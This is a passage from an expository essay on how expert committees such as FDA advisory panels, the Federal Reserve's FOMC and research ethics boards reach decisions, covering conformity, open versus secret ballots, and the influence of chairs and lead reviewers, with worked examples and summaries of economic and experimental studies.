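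Chan and Markou tested several other explanations. They adjusted for the total value of members' conflicts of interest and found that panels with larger conflicts had broader discussions, perhaps because the members with industry ties also had the most expertise. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules should therefore have made discussions narrower. Their results also held when they used only data from within three years of the switch, when they compared meetings with the same chair, and when they looked at panels on which at least 75% of the members had served both before and after. They found no significant change in public interest in the panels, as measured by internet searches and Wall Street Journal articles.

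These checks are convincing for discussion and unanimity, because there are hundreds of meetings to compare. They are less convincing for drug safety, because dividing 11 withdrawals into smaller groups leaves almost nothing to analyze. None of the checks can rule out that the FDA's own reviewers became more careful at the same time.

Nobody has measured the effect on wrong refusals, because the drugs that panels vote against rarely reach the market. The steady approval rate is only weak evidence that wrong refusals didn't increase. If companies brought better drugs to the panels after 2007, for example, the panels should have recommended a larger share of them.

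### Why unanimity doesn't prove conformity

Independent members can agree very often if some cases are easy, so the fall in unanimous votes is not a direct measure of how much conformity the reform removed.

Suppose nine committee members vote independently, and half of their cases are easy and half are hard. Each member has a 98% chance of voting yes on an easy case and a 60% chance on a hard one. The members would all agree on 83% of the easy cases and 1% of the hard ones, so they would be unanimous in 42% of all cases even though no member followed another.

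An investigator who knew only that 79% of all votes were yes might assume that every case was equally hard. Under that assumption, nine independent members would be unanimous only 12% of the time, so the investigator would wrongly conclude that there was a lot of conformity.

A change in the mix of cases can also look like a change in behavior. If easy cases fell from half of the total to 30%, unanimity would fall from 42% to 26%, which is close to what happened at the FDA. One reason to suspect such a change is that the number of new drugs in Chan and Markou's data rose from 116 before the reform to 215 afterwards. Adjusting for differences between the meetings and questions removed about a third of the fall in unanimity, which suggests that changes in the cases or the panels explain part of it, but probably not all.

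Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, found more agreement on panels with more biostatisticians. The biostatisticians may have convinced the other members with good arguments, or the other members may have deferred to them on statistics.

In the meetings that Urfalino and Costa studied, unanimous votes fell from 45% to 36% after the reform, while other votes with a majority of at least 75% rose from 24% to 35%. Their combined share barely changed, from 69% to 71%. If the reform had mainly coincided with harder cases, one would expect more close votes, but their share fell slightly. This fits the idea that on some panels one or two members had been going along with a large majority and then stopped, though the sample was only 38 votes before the reform and 83 after it.

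### Finding conformity in a committee's records

A committee that wants to know how much its members conform should first check where the dissenters were in the voting order. If nine members vote in turn, the result is 7 to 2, and the order makes no difference, both dissenters will be among the first three voters about 8% of the time (3 of the 36 possible pairs of places). One such vote is weak evidence of conformity. But if both dissenters are among the first three in six of twenty 7-to-2 votes, when chance would produce one or two, later members are probably following earlier ones.

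This test works best if the committee draws the order by lot, because otherwise the most skeptical members might like to sit near the start. A committee that votes simultaneously can apply the same test to its speaking order, as Broniatowski and Magee did. Either way, the pattern can't show whether later members found earlier ones convincing or were embarrassed to disagree.

Written judgements from before the meeting show who changed sides, but not why. To find out, the committee could ask members again in private after the vote. A member who switched to yes and now thinks the drug is safe was persuaded, either by the arguments or by the other members' opinions. A member who switched but still privately thinks it's dangerous was probably going along with the group, and a committee should be very worried if this happens often.

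Committees that vote on several questions in one meeting provide further evidence about conformity. By the time an FDA panel votes on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, members may already know how everyone voted on safety. If dissenters on the safety vote keep joining the majority on later questions, they may have tired of being in the minority. They may also think the drug is unsafe but still worth having, so the investigator has to read their explanations. Chan and Markou found similar results when they used only the first vote of each meeting. A committee could keep earlier results from influencing later votes by collecting all the votes before revealing any of them.

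Speaking time is easy to measure from a transcript. On a committee of nine, an equal share is 11%. A toxicologist who takes up 40% of a meeting about liver damage may just be doing a good job. But if the same person takes up 40% of every meeting, whatever the subject, and the others nearly always vote the same way as that person, he or she may have too much influence. Counting how often members ask each other questions would help distinguish a lively discussion from a series of speeches.

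All these patterns take many votes to detect. Newham and Midjord had hundreds of questions, while a committee that votes five times a year would need four years to collect twenty votes. Such a committee will learn more by comparing private judgements with final votes than by studying the seating plan.

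## Choosing an open or a secret ballot

FDA panel members now vote at the same time, but anyone can look up afterwards how each member voted. A committee could instead keep the names hidden permanently. A ballot is open if each vote is ever linked to a named member, and secret otherwise. In practice, committees use four arrangements, which protect members from different people.

| What people learn | When colleagues can reward or punish a vote | When an employer, a sponsor or the public can |
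|---|---|---|
| Each vote as the member casts it | During the vote and afterwards | During the vote if they are present, and afterwards |
| Each vote by name, once voting has closed | Afterwards | Afterwards |
| Only the totals | If they can guess who voted how | If they can guess who voted how |
| Only the decision | If members can see each other's votes | They can only target the committee as a whole |

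Under all four arrangements, anyone can make a promise or a threat to a member before the vote, but it has little effect if that person can't find out whether the member complied.

Publishing only the decision doesn't protect members from pressure by their colleagues on the committee. If an ethics board votes by a show of hands behind closed doors, newspapers won't learn who objected to a study, but a head of department on the board will. A board that worries about this pressure needs a secret ballot, on paper or by button.

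Even in a secret ballot, publishing the total can reveal how individual members voted. A 9 to 0 result shows how all nine voted. After an 8 to 1 result, a stranger has a one in nine chance of guessing the dissenter, but colleagues who heard one member object for an hour will know who it was. If approval must be unanimous, announcing an approval reveals every vote, even if the total isn't published.

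### Bentham's rule and its exceptions

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted votes to be open as a rule, because open voting exposes voters to "the tribunal of public opinion". In *Political Tactics* (1791), which Urfalino and Costa discuss, he made an exception for cases where the harm a voter might face from particular people outweighs what the public can gain by watching.

Bentham also saw that secrecy works only against some interests. He called an interest factitious if the voter gains or loses only when somebody knows how he voted, as when he has sold his vote to a stranger, and natural if he gains or loses whether or not anyone knows. As an example of a natural interest, his French translator, Etienne Dumont, gave a vote that would get the voter's father or son a lucrative post.

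A physician on a drug panel who hopes the manufacturer will hire her for its next trial has a factitious interest, which depends on the manufacturer knowing how she voted. A secret ballot would free her to vote as she thinks right. A physician who owns shares in the manufacturer has a natural interest, because the shares rise if the drug is approved, whoever voted for it. A secret ballot would not change that incentive, and it would stop critics from seeing how she voted.

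The FDA ignored this difference in its 2008 rules on conflicts of interest. It added up shares, consulting fees and other income, and normally excluded anyone whose total was above $50,000. Urfalino and Costa think this is defensible, because a physician who works with a company for years probably comes to share its outlook and would favor its drugs even in a secret ballot. They admit they have no systematic data to support this. They are probably right about some physicians, but a young researcher with one contract could easily fear a company without liking its drugs.

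The economist Thomas Schelling argued that secrecy protects voters only if it is compulsory. If members are allowed to show their ballots, a company can ask for a photograph of the ballot, and a member who refuses will be suspected of voting against the company's wishes. A committee that wants this protection therefore has to make it impossible for members to prove how they voted. Telling people how they voted does less harm, because they could be lying.

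### Why nobody proposed secret votes at the FDA

A secret ballot would have been an obvious response to the suspicion that FDA panel members were afraid of the drug industry or of each other. Yet Urfalino and Costa found only one mention of it in the agency's documents, a sentence dismissing the idea because each opinion should be "clearly understood and identified with that expert". Critics of the agency didn't ask for secret votes either.

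Urfalino and Costa suggest four reasons for this silence. The FDA itself gave only one of them, the one about linking opinions to the experts who hold them. The agency wants the expert's reasoning as well as the vote, and it is hard to publish a signed explanation of an anonymous vote. This reason is weaker than it looks, since Urfalino and Costa also report that many members give no explanation or mention a single point. A committee could also publish its reasons without signatures, although colleagues might recognize who wrote them.

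Another reason is that both the FDA and its critics saw industry ties as shared interests, which secrecy can't remove. The panels also exist partly to make the agency's decisions visible. If members praised a drug in public and then secretly voted against it, people would suspect them of dishonesty.

The remaining reason is that unanimous votes would often reveal everyone's choice anyway. Urfalino and Costa counted 45% of votes as unanimous, and they cite a study by Diana Zuckerman in which 27 of 50 votes on approving or withdrawing drugs were unanimous. This argument overlooks that dissenters are the ones who need protection. A member who votes against all the others prevents a unanimous result, so a secret ballot always gives a lone dissenter some cover. Unanimity exposes only members who agree with each other, and a company that wanted to punish a 9 to 0 refusal would have to stop working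 with all nine experts.

### How members try to look competent

Economists have modeled how the ballot affects members with career concerns, who want to look competent or loyal to the people who control their reputation and future posts. They reach different conclusions about which ballot is better, mostly because their models differ in what members know and whether members talk to each other.

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models a committee whose members exchange information before voting and care about both making a good decision and seeming well informed. Competent people tend to see the same truth, so if two members disagree, outsiders can infer that at least one is mistaken. Members therefore have a reason to hide their disagreements from outsiders.

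The same wish to seem well informed makes a surprising decision more attractive. Suppose everyone expects a committee to refuse a drug. It would normally approve the drug only if its members' private evidence was consistently favorable, so approval suggests that they agreed. Refusal could mean that they agreed or were divided. To look well informed, the committee may therefore approve a drug that it should narrowly refuse.

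According to *Decision Making in Committees* (Levy, 2007), outsiders who see only a committee's decision judge each member by that decision. Members then lean towards whatever the committee was already biased towards, and the voting rule can be the source of that bias. For example, according to the paper, members of a secretive committee vote against a reform more often if it needs a supermajority.

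Suppose a committee of three must approve a drug unanimously and publishes only its decision. If it approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, everyone knows all three members were wrong. If it refuses a drug that turns out to be good, each member can hope people blame the other two. Voting no is safer for a member's reputation, so unanimity becomes even harder to reach. A committee that chose its threshold by weighing wrong approvals against wrong refusals would get more refusals than it planned.

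In Levy's model, committee members vote against expectations too often when their votes are named, because doing so can make them look clever. Levy also found that a secret ballot can produce better decisions than an open one if the committee has the right voting threshold, so it makes sense to choose the ballot and the threshold together.

Fehrler and Hughes (2016) point out in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* that committee members in Visser and Swank's model can talk but don't know how competent they are, while those in Levy's model know how competent they are but can't talk. Real committee members talk, and most of them probably have some idea of how well they understand the file, so neither model fits them exactly.

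### When members fear blame

A member may also worry about being blamed for a no vote, whether or not it was right. *Social Pressure, Transparency, and Voting in Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2019) describes a case where this fear can improve decisions. Each member judges one aspect of a project and gives it too much weight. Approval must be unanimous, so a good project often fails because of one mediocre feature. Members become less strict when someone who wants the project approved, such as its sponsor, blames those who vote no.

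Suppose a statistician, a cardiologist and a toxicologist each give a drug a score between −1 and 1, with every score equally likely and 0 meaning no better than existing treatment. Approval requires all three votes. If each votes yes only when their own score is above 0, the committee approves 12.5% of drugs. Total quality is highest if each accepts any score above −0.5, because a drug that is slightly worse for the heart can still be worth having if it works very well. The committee would then approve 42.2% of drugs.

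How close the committee gets to that figure depends on how much members fear blame, measured here on the same scale as the scores, and on the ballot:

| Cost to a member of taking the blame | Approved with named votes | Approved if only the decision is public |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.28 | 42.2% | 18.9% |
| 1.16 | 100% | 42.2% |

When votes are named, a member who votes no is certain to be blamed. When only the decision is public, the sponsor has to guess who voted no and spreads the blame over three people. Mild fear of blame is therefore useful only if votes are named. If the fear is strong and votes are named, the committee approves everything, because members would rather approve even the worst drug than take the blame for rejecting it.

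Name-Correa and Yildirim conclude that votes should be named when the fear is weak, published only as totals when it is moderate, and secret when it is strong. They mention that since the 1977 trial of Leroy Barnes, the head of a large drug-trafficking network, US courts have increasingly used fully anonymous juries when jurors might fear retaliation. Robert's Rules of Order, the standard American manual for meetings, also recommends secret ballots for admitting members and for putting them on trial.

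This argument for named votes depends on members being too strict to begin with. Name-Correa and Yildirim find that a secret ballot is always better if the threshold for approval is low enough, because the main danger is then approving too much. A secret ballot is also better if people blame members more for voting yes than for voting no, since named votes would then make a strict committee even stricter. On a drug panel, patients in the audience may blame members for voting no, while newspapers may blame them years later for voting yes, so the case for named votes depends on which blame is stronger.

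### When members want a particular result

Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2022), in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, combine career concerns with a private preference for one result. A member's payoff has three parts:

payoff = *φ* · *r* + *α* (if the decision is right) + *γ* (if the member's preferred side wins)

Here *r* is the probability, as judged by an outside observer who eventually learns the right answer, that the member is competent and voted correctly. The weight *φ* is how much the member cares about *r*. Competent members know the right answer, incompetent members have no information about it, and any member may abstain.

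If each member's vote is made public, a correct vote improves that member's reputation. If only the totals are public, all members share the credit, so on a committee of nine a correct vote is worth a ninth as much to the member who cast it. Naming the votes therefore gives members a stronger reason to try to vote correctly, which helps when they know the answer but hurts when they are guessing.

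The numbers Mattozzi and Nakaguma chose for their experiment illustrate both effects. Three members vote, and each has a 50% chance of being competent. A right decision earns every member 10 points. A correct vote earns 9 extra points in the "public" version and 1 in the "secret" version.

A competent member who would get 14 points if the wrong side won would vote honestly in public but not in secret. This assumes that the other competent members vote correctly and the incompetent ones vote for their preferred side, so that each of the other two members votes correctly 75% of the time. This member's vote decides the outcome only when the other two split, which happens 37.5% of the time. In that case, voting for the wrong side gains 14 points and loses 10, so the average gain across all cases is 1.5 points. That is more than the 1 point for a correct vote in secret, but far less than the 9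 points for a correct vote in public.

An incompetent member may instead get just 1 point if their preferred side wins. This member has reason to abstain and leave the decision to people who know the answer. If the other incompetent members abstain too, a blind vote loses this member 1 point on average through worse decisions, but because it is correct half the time, it also earns 0.5 points in a secret ballot and 4.5 in a public one. The member therefore abstains in secret but votes in public, where abstaining would look like an admission of ignorance.

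The effect on accuracy should be large. If competent members vote correctly and the rest abstain, the committee is right 93.8% of the time. If the incompetent members instead vote for their preferred side, it is right 84.4% of the time. If all members vote for their preferred side, the committee does no better than chance.

Mattozzi and Nakaguma tested this with 216 students in Bologna. When the private preference was strong, 79% of informed students voted correctly against it in public, compared with 41% in secret. Groups made the right decision 78% of the time in public and 66% in secret. When the preference was weak, 50% of uninformed students abstained in secret but only 22% in public. Groups were then right about equally often, 85% of the time in secret and 84% in public. In the last five rounds, after students had had time to learn, groups were right 89% of the time in secret and 77%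 in public.

Students voted more honestly in secret than the theory predicts, so secrecy did less damage than predicted. But nobody in this experiment learned how anyone else had voted. The "public" version only paid more for a correct vote, so the results show how people respond to that incentive, not how they feel about being watched.

In the model, the advantage of a secret ballot for experts with weak biases also depends on abstentions. If a committee doesn't allow them, or counts them as no votes, uninformed members can't avoid affecting the result, and most of the advantage disappears. Publishing only the decision would encourage abstaining even more than publishing the vote totals would, since each member's reputation would then depend on the group being right.

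People may eventually learn that a committee was wrong to approve a technology, but they rarely learn that it was wrong to reject one. Named votes on a drug panel may therefore reward caution more than accuracy.

### Publishing the number of conflicts

A committee can also choose how much to reveal about its members' conflicts of interest. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) describes a procedure in which experts submit sealed assessments and everyone later learns who wrote what. An auditor knows the direction of each expert's conflict. Once the assessments are final, the auditor can publish every expert's conflict by name, only the number of experts with a conflict in each direction, or nothing.

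Suppose nine experts assess a drug, and the auditor reveals that six have a tie that favors approval and three have one that favors refusal. If eight vote yes, at least two experts voted against their interest, which a reader can take into account. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that this count is exactly as informative about the drug as a full list of names, as long as the experts behave the same way in both cases.

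Publicly naming the experts who have conflicts of interest can weaken their incentive to follow the evidence. If everybody knows that Dr. Smith consulted for the manufacturer and Dr. Smith wrongly backs its drug, people blame the money, and Dr. Smith's reputation for competence suffers less than it would if nobody knew about the tie. In a large panel where almost everyone follows their conflict, the reputational reward for following the evidence instead is four times as large if the auditor publishes nothing as it is if the auditor names the conflicted experts. It is five times as large if the auditor publishes only how many there are.

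This is a clever result, but the model includes only a reputation for ability. A real Dr. Smith would also worry about looking corrupt, and publishing the conflict would increase that worry. The 1 to 4 to 5 ratio also depends on the assumptions that conflicts are equally likely to point in either direction and that outsiders can't work out the names. Neither assumption fits a panel whose members list their consulting work in every article they publish. The idea might suit a new committee that keeps a confidential register, but no experiment has tested it yet.

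### Experiments with visible and hidden votes

In Fehrler and Hughes's experiment, 132 students in Zurich worked in groups of three, with two committee members and a third student who observed them. The members had to work out whether a jar was red or blue. On average, a quarter of them knew the color for certain, and the rest had a clue that was right 55% of the time. The two members could exchange messages before voting. The committee chose red only if both voted for it, so red corresponds to approving a product and blue to refusing it.

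The observer then estimated how likely each member was to be well informed, and the members' pay depended entirely on that estimate.

| What the observer saw | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Only the decision | 28.3% | 25.8% |
| The decision and named votes | 15.5% | 46.1% |
| Named votes and the whole discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% |

Attaching members' names to their votes cut wrong approvals by almost half but nearly doubled wrong refusals. A poorly informed member who changed sides after talking to a better informed one risked looking ignorant, so members stuck to their own clues. The unanimous vote needed for approval became rare when two people held different clues. If half of all products are dangerous, an open ballot is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is more than 1.6 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

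Named votes did harm even when the discussion stayed private. The theory had predicted otherwise, because members could safely pool what they knew in private. But some well-informed members didn't honestly share what they had seen. They may have realized that a correct vote looks more impressive when the other member gets it wrong.

The result also contradicts Levy's claim that secrecy makes a committee more reluctant to approve a change. Here secrecy made approval easier, because members could talk and had no reason to defend their first opinion. The Zurich experiment seems closer to a real committee in this respect. But these committees had only two members, who gained nothing from the decision being right in itself. A cardiologist who cares about patients would probably be more willing to change sides in public than these members were.

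Jury research provides some evidence on groups that have to reach agreement. *The effects of jury size and polling method* (Kerr and MacCoun, 1985) studied 612 undergraduates on mock juries of different sizes that took either open or secret polls. *Jury Performance*, a University of Oregon course page summarizing jury research, reports that juries are more likely to end without a verdict if they use secret ballots. One would expect this if some people give in only because others can see them holding out.

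If a jury can't agree, another jury may have to hear the case, while an approval committee that can't reach its threshold usually refuses the product. If the jury finding carries over, a committee that needs a unanimous yes would refuse more often with a secret ballot, the opposite of what happened in Zurich. The Zurich students feared looking ignorant to an outsider, whereas jurors mostly face pressure from each other. Whether secrecy makes a committee stricter therefore seems to depend on whether its members worry more about outsiders or about each other.

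### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best evidence from a real committee comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. When all seats are filled, it has seven governors in Washington and 12 presidents of regional banks, and 12 of these 19 members vote at any meeting. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed nobody kept the recordings.

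Most members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) learned in October 1993, after pressure from Congress, that the staff had archived typed transcripts of their meetings all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later all future ones, with a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) uses this change as a natural experiment, since the members had neither chosen nor expected it. The committee's chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

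This change affected how much of the discussion became public. The committee already published its members' votes by name, and those votes were nearly always close to unanimous. The episode can therefore show how experts react when they learn that outsiders will read their words, but it provides only indirect evidence of what a secret ballot would do.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared members' statements before and after the change and found that it made members less willing to disagree. They objected to Greenspan's proposals less often. In their summary for VoxEU, Meade and Stasavage add that prepared statements replaced off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions, which may mean less real deliberation.

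A simple comparison like this could reflect changes in the economy, since people have less to argue about in a calm year. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newcomers have more to prove, so they should react more strongly to publicity. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis bank, said that "a young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more moderately.

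Newcomers conformed more when members responded to Greenspan's proposal. They spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language than experienced members. But earlier in the meeting, when members presented their views of the economy, newcomers used more numbers and covered more topics. They seem to have prepared harder because they knew that people would read what they said.

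To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member influenced the topics that others later discussed. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan. This suggests that the better preparation was worth at least as much as the lost dissent, although people can pick up a colleague's topic without learning anything useful.

The newest study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), tries to measure whether members were right. It analyzes 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before the change, 29% of governors' recommendations were for a rate clearly different from the chair's. Afterwards, that share fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share for regional presidents fell by less.

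Yet Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that members made correct recommendations more often when they expected publication. Presidents usually wanted higher interest rates than governors, and expecting publication brought the two groups' recommendations closer together. The paper's main explanation is that members who want to look competent and unbiased stop pushing their favorite policy. Publicity improved recommendations in recessions but made them worse in booms.

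These estimates depend on a model of which policy was right at each meeting, so they are less certain than the fall in disagreement. Still, they are a reason not to judge a voting procedure only by how much committee members argue. Some of the disagreement that disappeared in 1993 may have come from members defending their usual positions.

Publication can also move the real discussion elsewhere. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) predicts that experts who must publish transcripts will hold pre-meetings in private. Federal Reserve policy discourages the whole committee from meeting outside official sessions, but it doesn't discourage conversations between two members. An approval committee with fewer restrictions could decide a case in private and then stage the debate at the official meeting.

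### Matching the ballot to the pressure

A committee should first ask who could sway its members, and whether that person needs to know how they voted. If a threat or promise works only when the vote is known, the committee can defeat it by hiding the vote from the person making it. But if a member gains from the result itself, hiding the vote makes the problem worse.

When the pressure comes from colleagues or the chair, the committee needs at least a simultaneous vote. This is enough if members only fear being swayed during the vote. If they fear for their next appointment, the committee needs a ballot that even the chair can't trace, because releasing names ten minutes later would renew that fear.

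When pressure comes from an employer or sponsor who could end a contract, the committee should publish only the totals or only the decision, and make it impossible for members to prove how they voted. Totals are much more informative, since votes of 9 to 0 and 5 to 4 can lead to the same decision. But a unanimous total reveals every member's vote, so a committee that is often unanimous could send the totals in confidence to the official who decides and publish only the decision. Publishing names after a delay is probably a weak substitute, since the Federal Reserve's members changed their behavior even though the transcripts would not be released for five years.

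A committee has reason to record votes by name when some members own shares in the product or would vote for it out of loyalty. Excluding those members is better, because a named vote lets critics see the bias but still counts the biased vote. Excluding them also makes a secret ballot safer, since fewer of the remaining members have something to hide.

Pressure from the public is the most difficult case, because the public includes both watchdogs who want careful decisions and people who may harass a member over an unpopular vote. Named votes seem right as long as members face nothing worse than criticism. If members receive threats, the committee should switch to a secret ballot and publish a detailed, unsigned account of the arguments on both sides, so watchdogs can still criticize the reasoning.

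## Limiting the influence of the chair and the lead reviewer

A secret ballot hides a member's vote from the chair, but the chair may already have influenced that vote by steering the discussion. The lead reviewer, who studies a case in depth and presents it to the other members, can be just as influential, because they may know little about the case beyond that presentation. Most of the direct evidence on both roles comes from research ethics boards.

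### How a chair can steer a committee

A chair often has no special formal power. Johnson, Brown and Hickman, in *Is 'duplicative' really duplication?*, point out that the chair of a US committee on animal experiments has the same legal rights as any other member when reviewing a study. An IRB can meet without its chair, according to UAMS's *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*. The chair's influence comes mostly from running the meeting.

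The chair's influence starts with the agenda. A chair can put a difficult study last, when members want to leave. Some chairs also choose the lead reviewer. At Mid Michigan College, the chair assigns the reviewers, who receive the complete file, while the other members review only a summary. A chair who wanted a study approved could assign it to a lenient reviewer and then stay silent during the meeting.

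Whoever decides who may address the committee affects which harms and benefits it hears about. *Regulatory scripting* counted the speakers at FDA meetings on the safety of medical devices already in use. Industry supplied 30% of them, the FDA 21% and individual patients 16%. At meetings on women's devices, patients made up 24% and industry 23%.

During the discussion, the chair decides whom to call on and when to sum up. If the chair says "it sounds as if we're all comfortable with this", a member with doubts has to oppose the proposal and also contradict the chair's account of the meeting. The chair can also call the vote before anyone has answered a member's question.

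The wording of the motion can affect the outcome more than any of this. Suppose two of nine board members want to approve a study as it stands, five want changes but would rather approve it unchanged than refuse it, and two want to refuse it. If the chair asks only whether to approve the study as submitted, it passes 7 to 2. But if members could choose between the original and a revised version, the revised one would presumably win 7 to 2, since even the two opponents would prefer a safer study. By asking only the first question, the chair can get the original approved without changing anyone's mind, even though only two members prefer it.

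The chair's own vote, the most visible of these powers, is probably the least important on a committee of nine.

### What happens at an IRB meeting

IRBs usually call the lead reviewer the "primary reviewer". Under written procedures at the hospital group Parkview and at Florida State University, the chair runs the meeting and the primary reviewers lead the other members through each study. NIH's *Tips for Preparing an IRB Member review* (2025) allows 3 to 5 minutes to present a straightforward study. The reviewer summarizes its purpose, design, risks and recruitment, and must end with a recommendation. Other members may then comment, and the board votes.

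*Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity* describes British ethics committees of up to 18 members, a third of them lay people, in which two members who have read the application closely lead the discussion. The chair collects questions for the researcher, who then joins the meeting to answer them. The members continue deliberating and usually decide by consensus, according to *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*.

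*Institutional Review Board Assessment* explains that US rules require an IRB's minutes to show who attended, what the board did, and how many members voted for, voted against or abstained. The minutes must also give the reasons for requiring changes or refusing a study, and summarize any controversial issues and how the board resolved them. They don't have to show how each member voted, who spoke or whether anyone changed their mind.

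Minutes are a poor guide to the influence of the chair or the reviewers. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* analyzed exercises in which several British committees reviewed the same application. Some committees whose minutes recorded similar discussions reached different decisions, and the minutes gave no clear reason why. Researchers have to listen to the meetings to find out who persuades whom.

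### Who does the talking

*The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) studied IRB meetings at eight of the 25 US academic medical centers with the most NIH funding. Primary reviewers and chairs contributed substantially to the discussion of each study, while the other members contributed little. An earlier report from the same project, *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009), found that members who were neither reviewer nor chair took part "only under unusual circumstances".

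Panels that review grant proposals seem to work similarly. One reviewer quoted in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* said that members not assigned to a proposal "rarely ask questions or comment".

Candilis and colleagues suggest that smaller boards might do the same work equally well. That's reasonable if the silent members add nothing. But one could also conclude that a board of 15 is wasting the knowledge of 12 people and should try to get them to speak. The recordings can't show which conclusion is right, because a member may stay silent because the study is simple, or because they have nothing to add, haven't read the file or are afraid to object.

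Community members, who are there partly to represent people outside the institution, have less influence than doctors. Lidz and colleagues found that medically trained reviewers played a significantly larger role in reviews. One lay member they interviewed thought that lay people, pharmacists, lawyers and nurses should be secondary reviewers and "really should not be primary reviewers". An attorney on another board thought a lay person's main job was to check whether the consent form fairly described the risks.

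This division of labor saves time, but a nurse may know better than a surgeon whether patients will put up with a weekly blood test. ACRP (2016), an association of clinical research professionals, asked the government for more guidance to ensure that members who represent particular groups take part in decisions. Counting them towards a quorum doesn't ensure that they do.

Primary reviewers may also be relying on other people's judgment. One reviewer told the researchers that if the NIH had funded a study, the board more or less accepted the science because "a lot of really good minds have already looked at this". This is sensible up to a point, since those earlier reviewers were experts. But if the primary reviewer relies on the NIH and the board relies on the primary reviewer, a 9 to 0 vote adds no new evidence about the science.

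Lidz's team, which recorded 20 meetings at ten medical centers, also compared the discussion of 104 applications with the federal criteria for approval. Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* reports that 98% of reviews included a discussion of informed consent. An approval committee's main task is to weigh a study's risks against its benefits, but only 13 applications adequately compared the two, and boards discussed the comparison for just 39 of the other 91. For the remaining 52 applications, half of the total, neither the researcher nor the board had properly dealt with it.

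Boards did better on reducing risk. They discussed it for 65 of the 82 applications that hadn't covered it adequately, though they left it unresolved in two of those cases. Lidz was impressed by how thoughtful the discussions were. But about half of the boards the team approached declined to take part, and boards with worse meetings may have been more likely to decline.

### Why do IRBs nearly always agree?

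The sociologist Laura Stark observed three IRBs for a year and recorded most of their meetings. She reports in *The Curious Case of IRB Voting* (2012) that members typically started with serious disagreements but almost always voted unanimously.

In *The Science of Meetings*, an advice column for people who run ethics boards, Cooper and McNair (2017) answer a chair whose members had started saying that if "Dr. X" wanted to approve a study, they would go along with it. This could mean that members with doubts kept them to themselves. Cooper and McNair add that experienced chairs may recognize the member who confesses after a meeting that they voted yes only to avoid causing trouble. Both worked for a company that runs such boards, so they had seen many meetings, but they don't say how often this happens.

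Members have good reason to worry about offending colleagues. *From anonymity to "open doors"*, based on interviews with people who work on IRBs, describes a scientist new to a board who was appalled by a colleague's badly planned study. The scientist did not want to raise it with the colleague outside the meeting, and the board "just kind of limped along with it". In *Members of the Same Club*, another interviewee describes a junior doctor who reviewed studies by senior doctors in his own department. The board warned him that his department might not like his criticism and told him he could step aside, but he carried on.

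Boards may also vote unanimously so often because they settle their disagreements by changing the study. An FDA panel can't rewrite the question it votes on, but an IRB can ask the researcher for a smaller dose, an extra blood test or a clearer consent form. A member who opposed the original study can then honestly vote for the revised one.

Suppose each of nine board members has an 80% chance of accepting a study as submitted, independently of the others. All nine would accept it 13% of the time. If revisions resolve nine out of ten objections, each member's chance of voting yes rises to 98%, and all nine vote yes 83% of the time. A board can therefore vote unanimously most of the time, as a conformist board would, even if no member conforms.

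IRBs ask for a lot of changes. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports that in Lidz's recordings, boards requested changes to the consent form in 88% of the cases where they discussed it, and often wanted changes to the research design too. Relias Media's *Study analyzes impact of investigator attendance on IRB review efficiency* reports that 125 studies needed an average of 5.6 letters and emails between board and researcher, and 1.8 meetings, before approval.

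Some of this negotiation takes place before the board meets. BYU's *Quick Guide for Reviews of Research Submissions* tells reviewers to discuss major concerns with the researcher beforehand whenever possible. Such negotiation isn't new. In a mid-1970s survey of US boards, summarized in the National Academies' *Protecting Participants and Facilitating Social and Behavioral Sciences Research*, boards modified or queried about half of the projects.

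Negotiation probably explains more of the unanimity than fear does, because Stark heard members disagree openly at the start of meetings, which frightened people don't usually do. But her account is also consistent with considerable deference. Members justified their opinions with facts, personal experience or professional experience, and professional experience persuaded the others most often. A retired teacher on the board can't check a surgeon's claim that "my patients cope with this easily", though the surgeon may be right.

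Changing the consent form can also hide a disagreement instead of resolving it. A member who thinks a study is too dangerous might settle for a clearer warning. The warning helps people decide whether to take part, but it doesn't make the study safer for those who do. Boards talked about consent in nearly every review and often didn't compare risks and benefits, so some members may have settled for the change that was easiest to get.

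To test whether members give in to the chair or lead reviewer, an investigator could ask them for their objections before the meeting and then check what happened to each one. If a member objected to a study's dose and the researcher lowered it, the board settled the disagreement. If a member dropped an objection without a change to the study or a new argument, the member may have given in.

### The weight of one chair's opinion

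IRB recordings show how much chairs talk, but not how much they change the decision. Economists have tried to measure a chair's effect on decisions using the records of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea (2004), in *Majority Rule, Consensus Building, and the Power of the Chairman*, studied Arthur Burns's time as chair, from 1970 to 1978. They used the records to work out which interest rate each member wanted, then estimated how much each preference affected the final choice. Burns's preference had close to half of the total weight.

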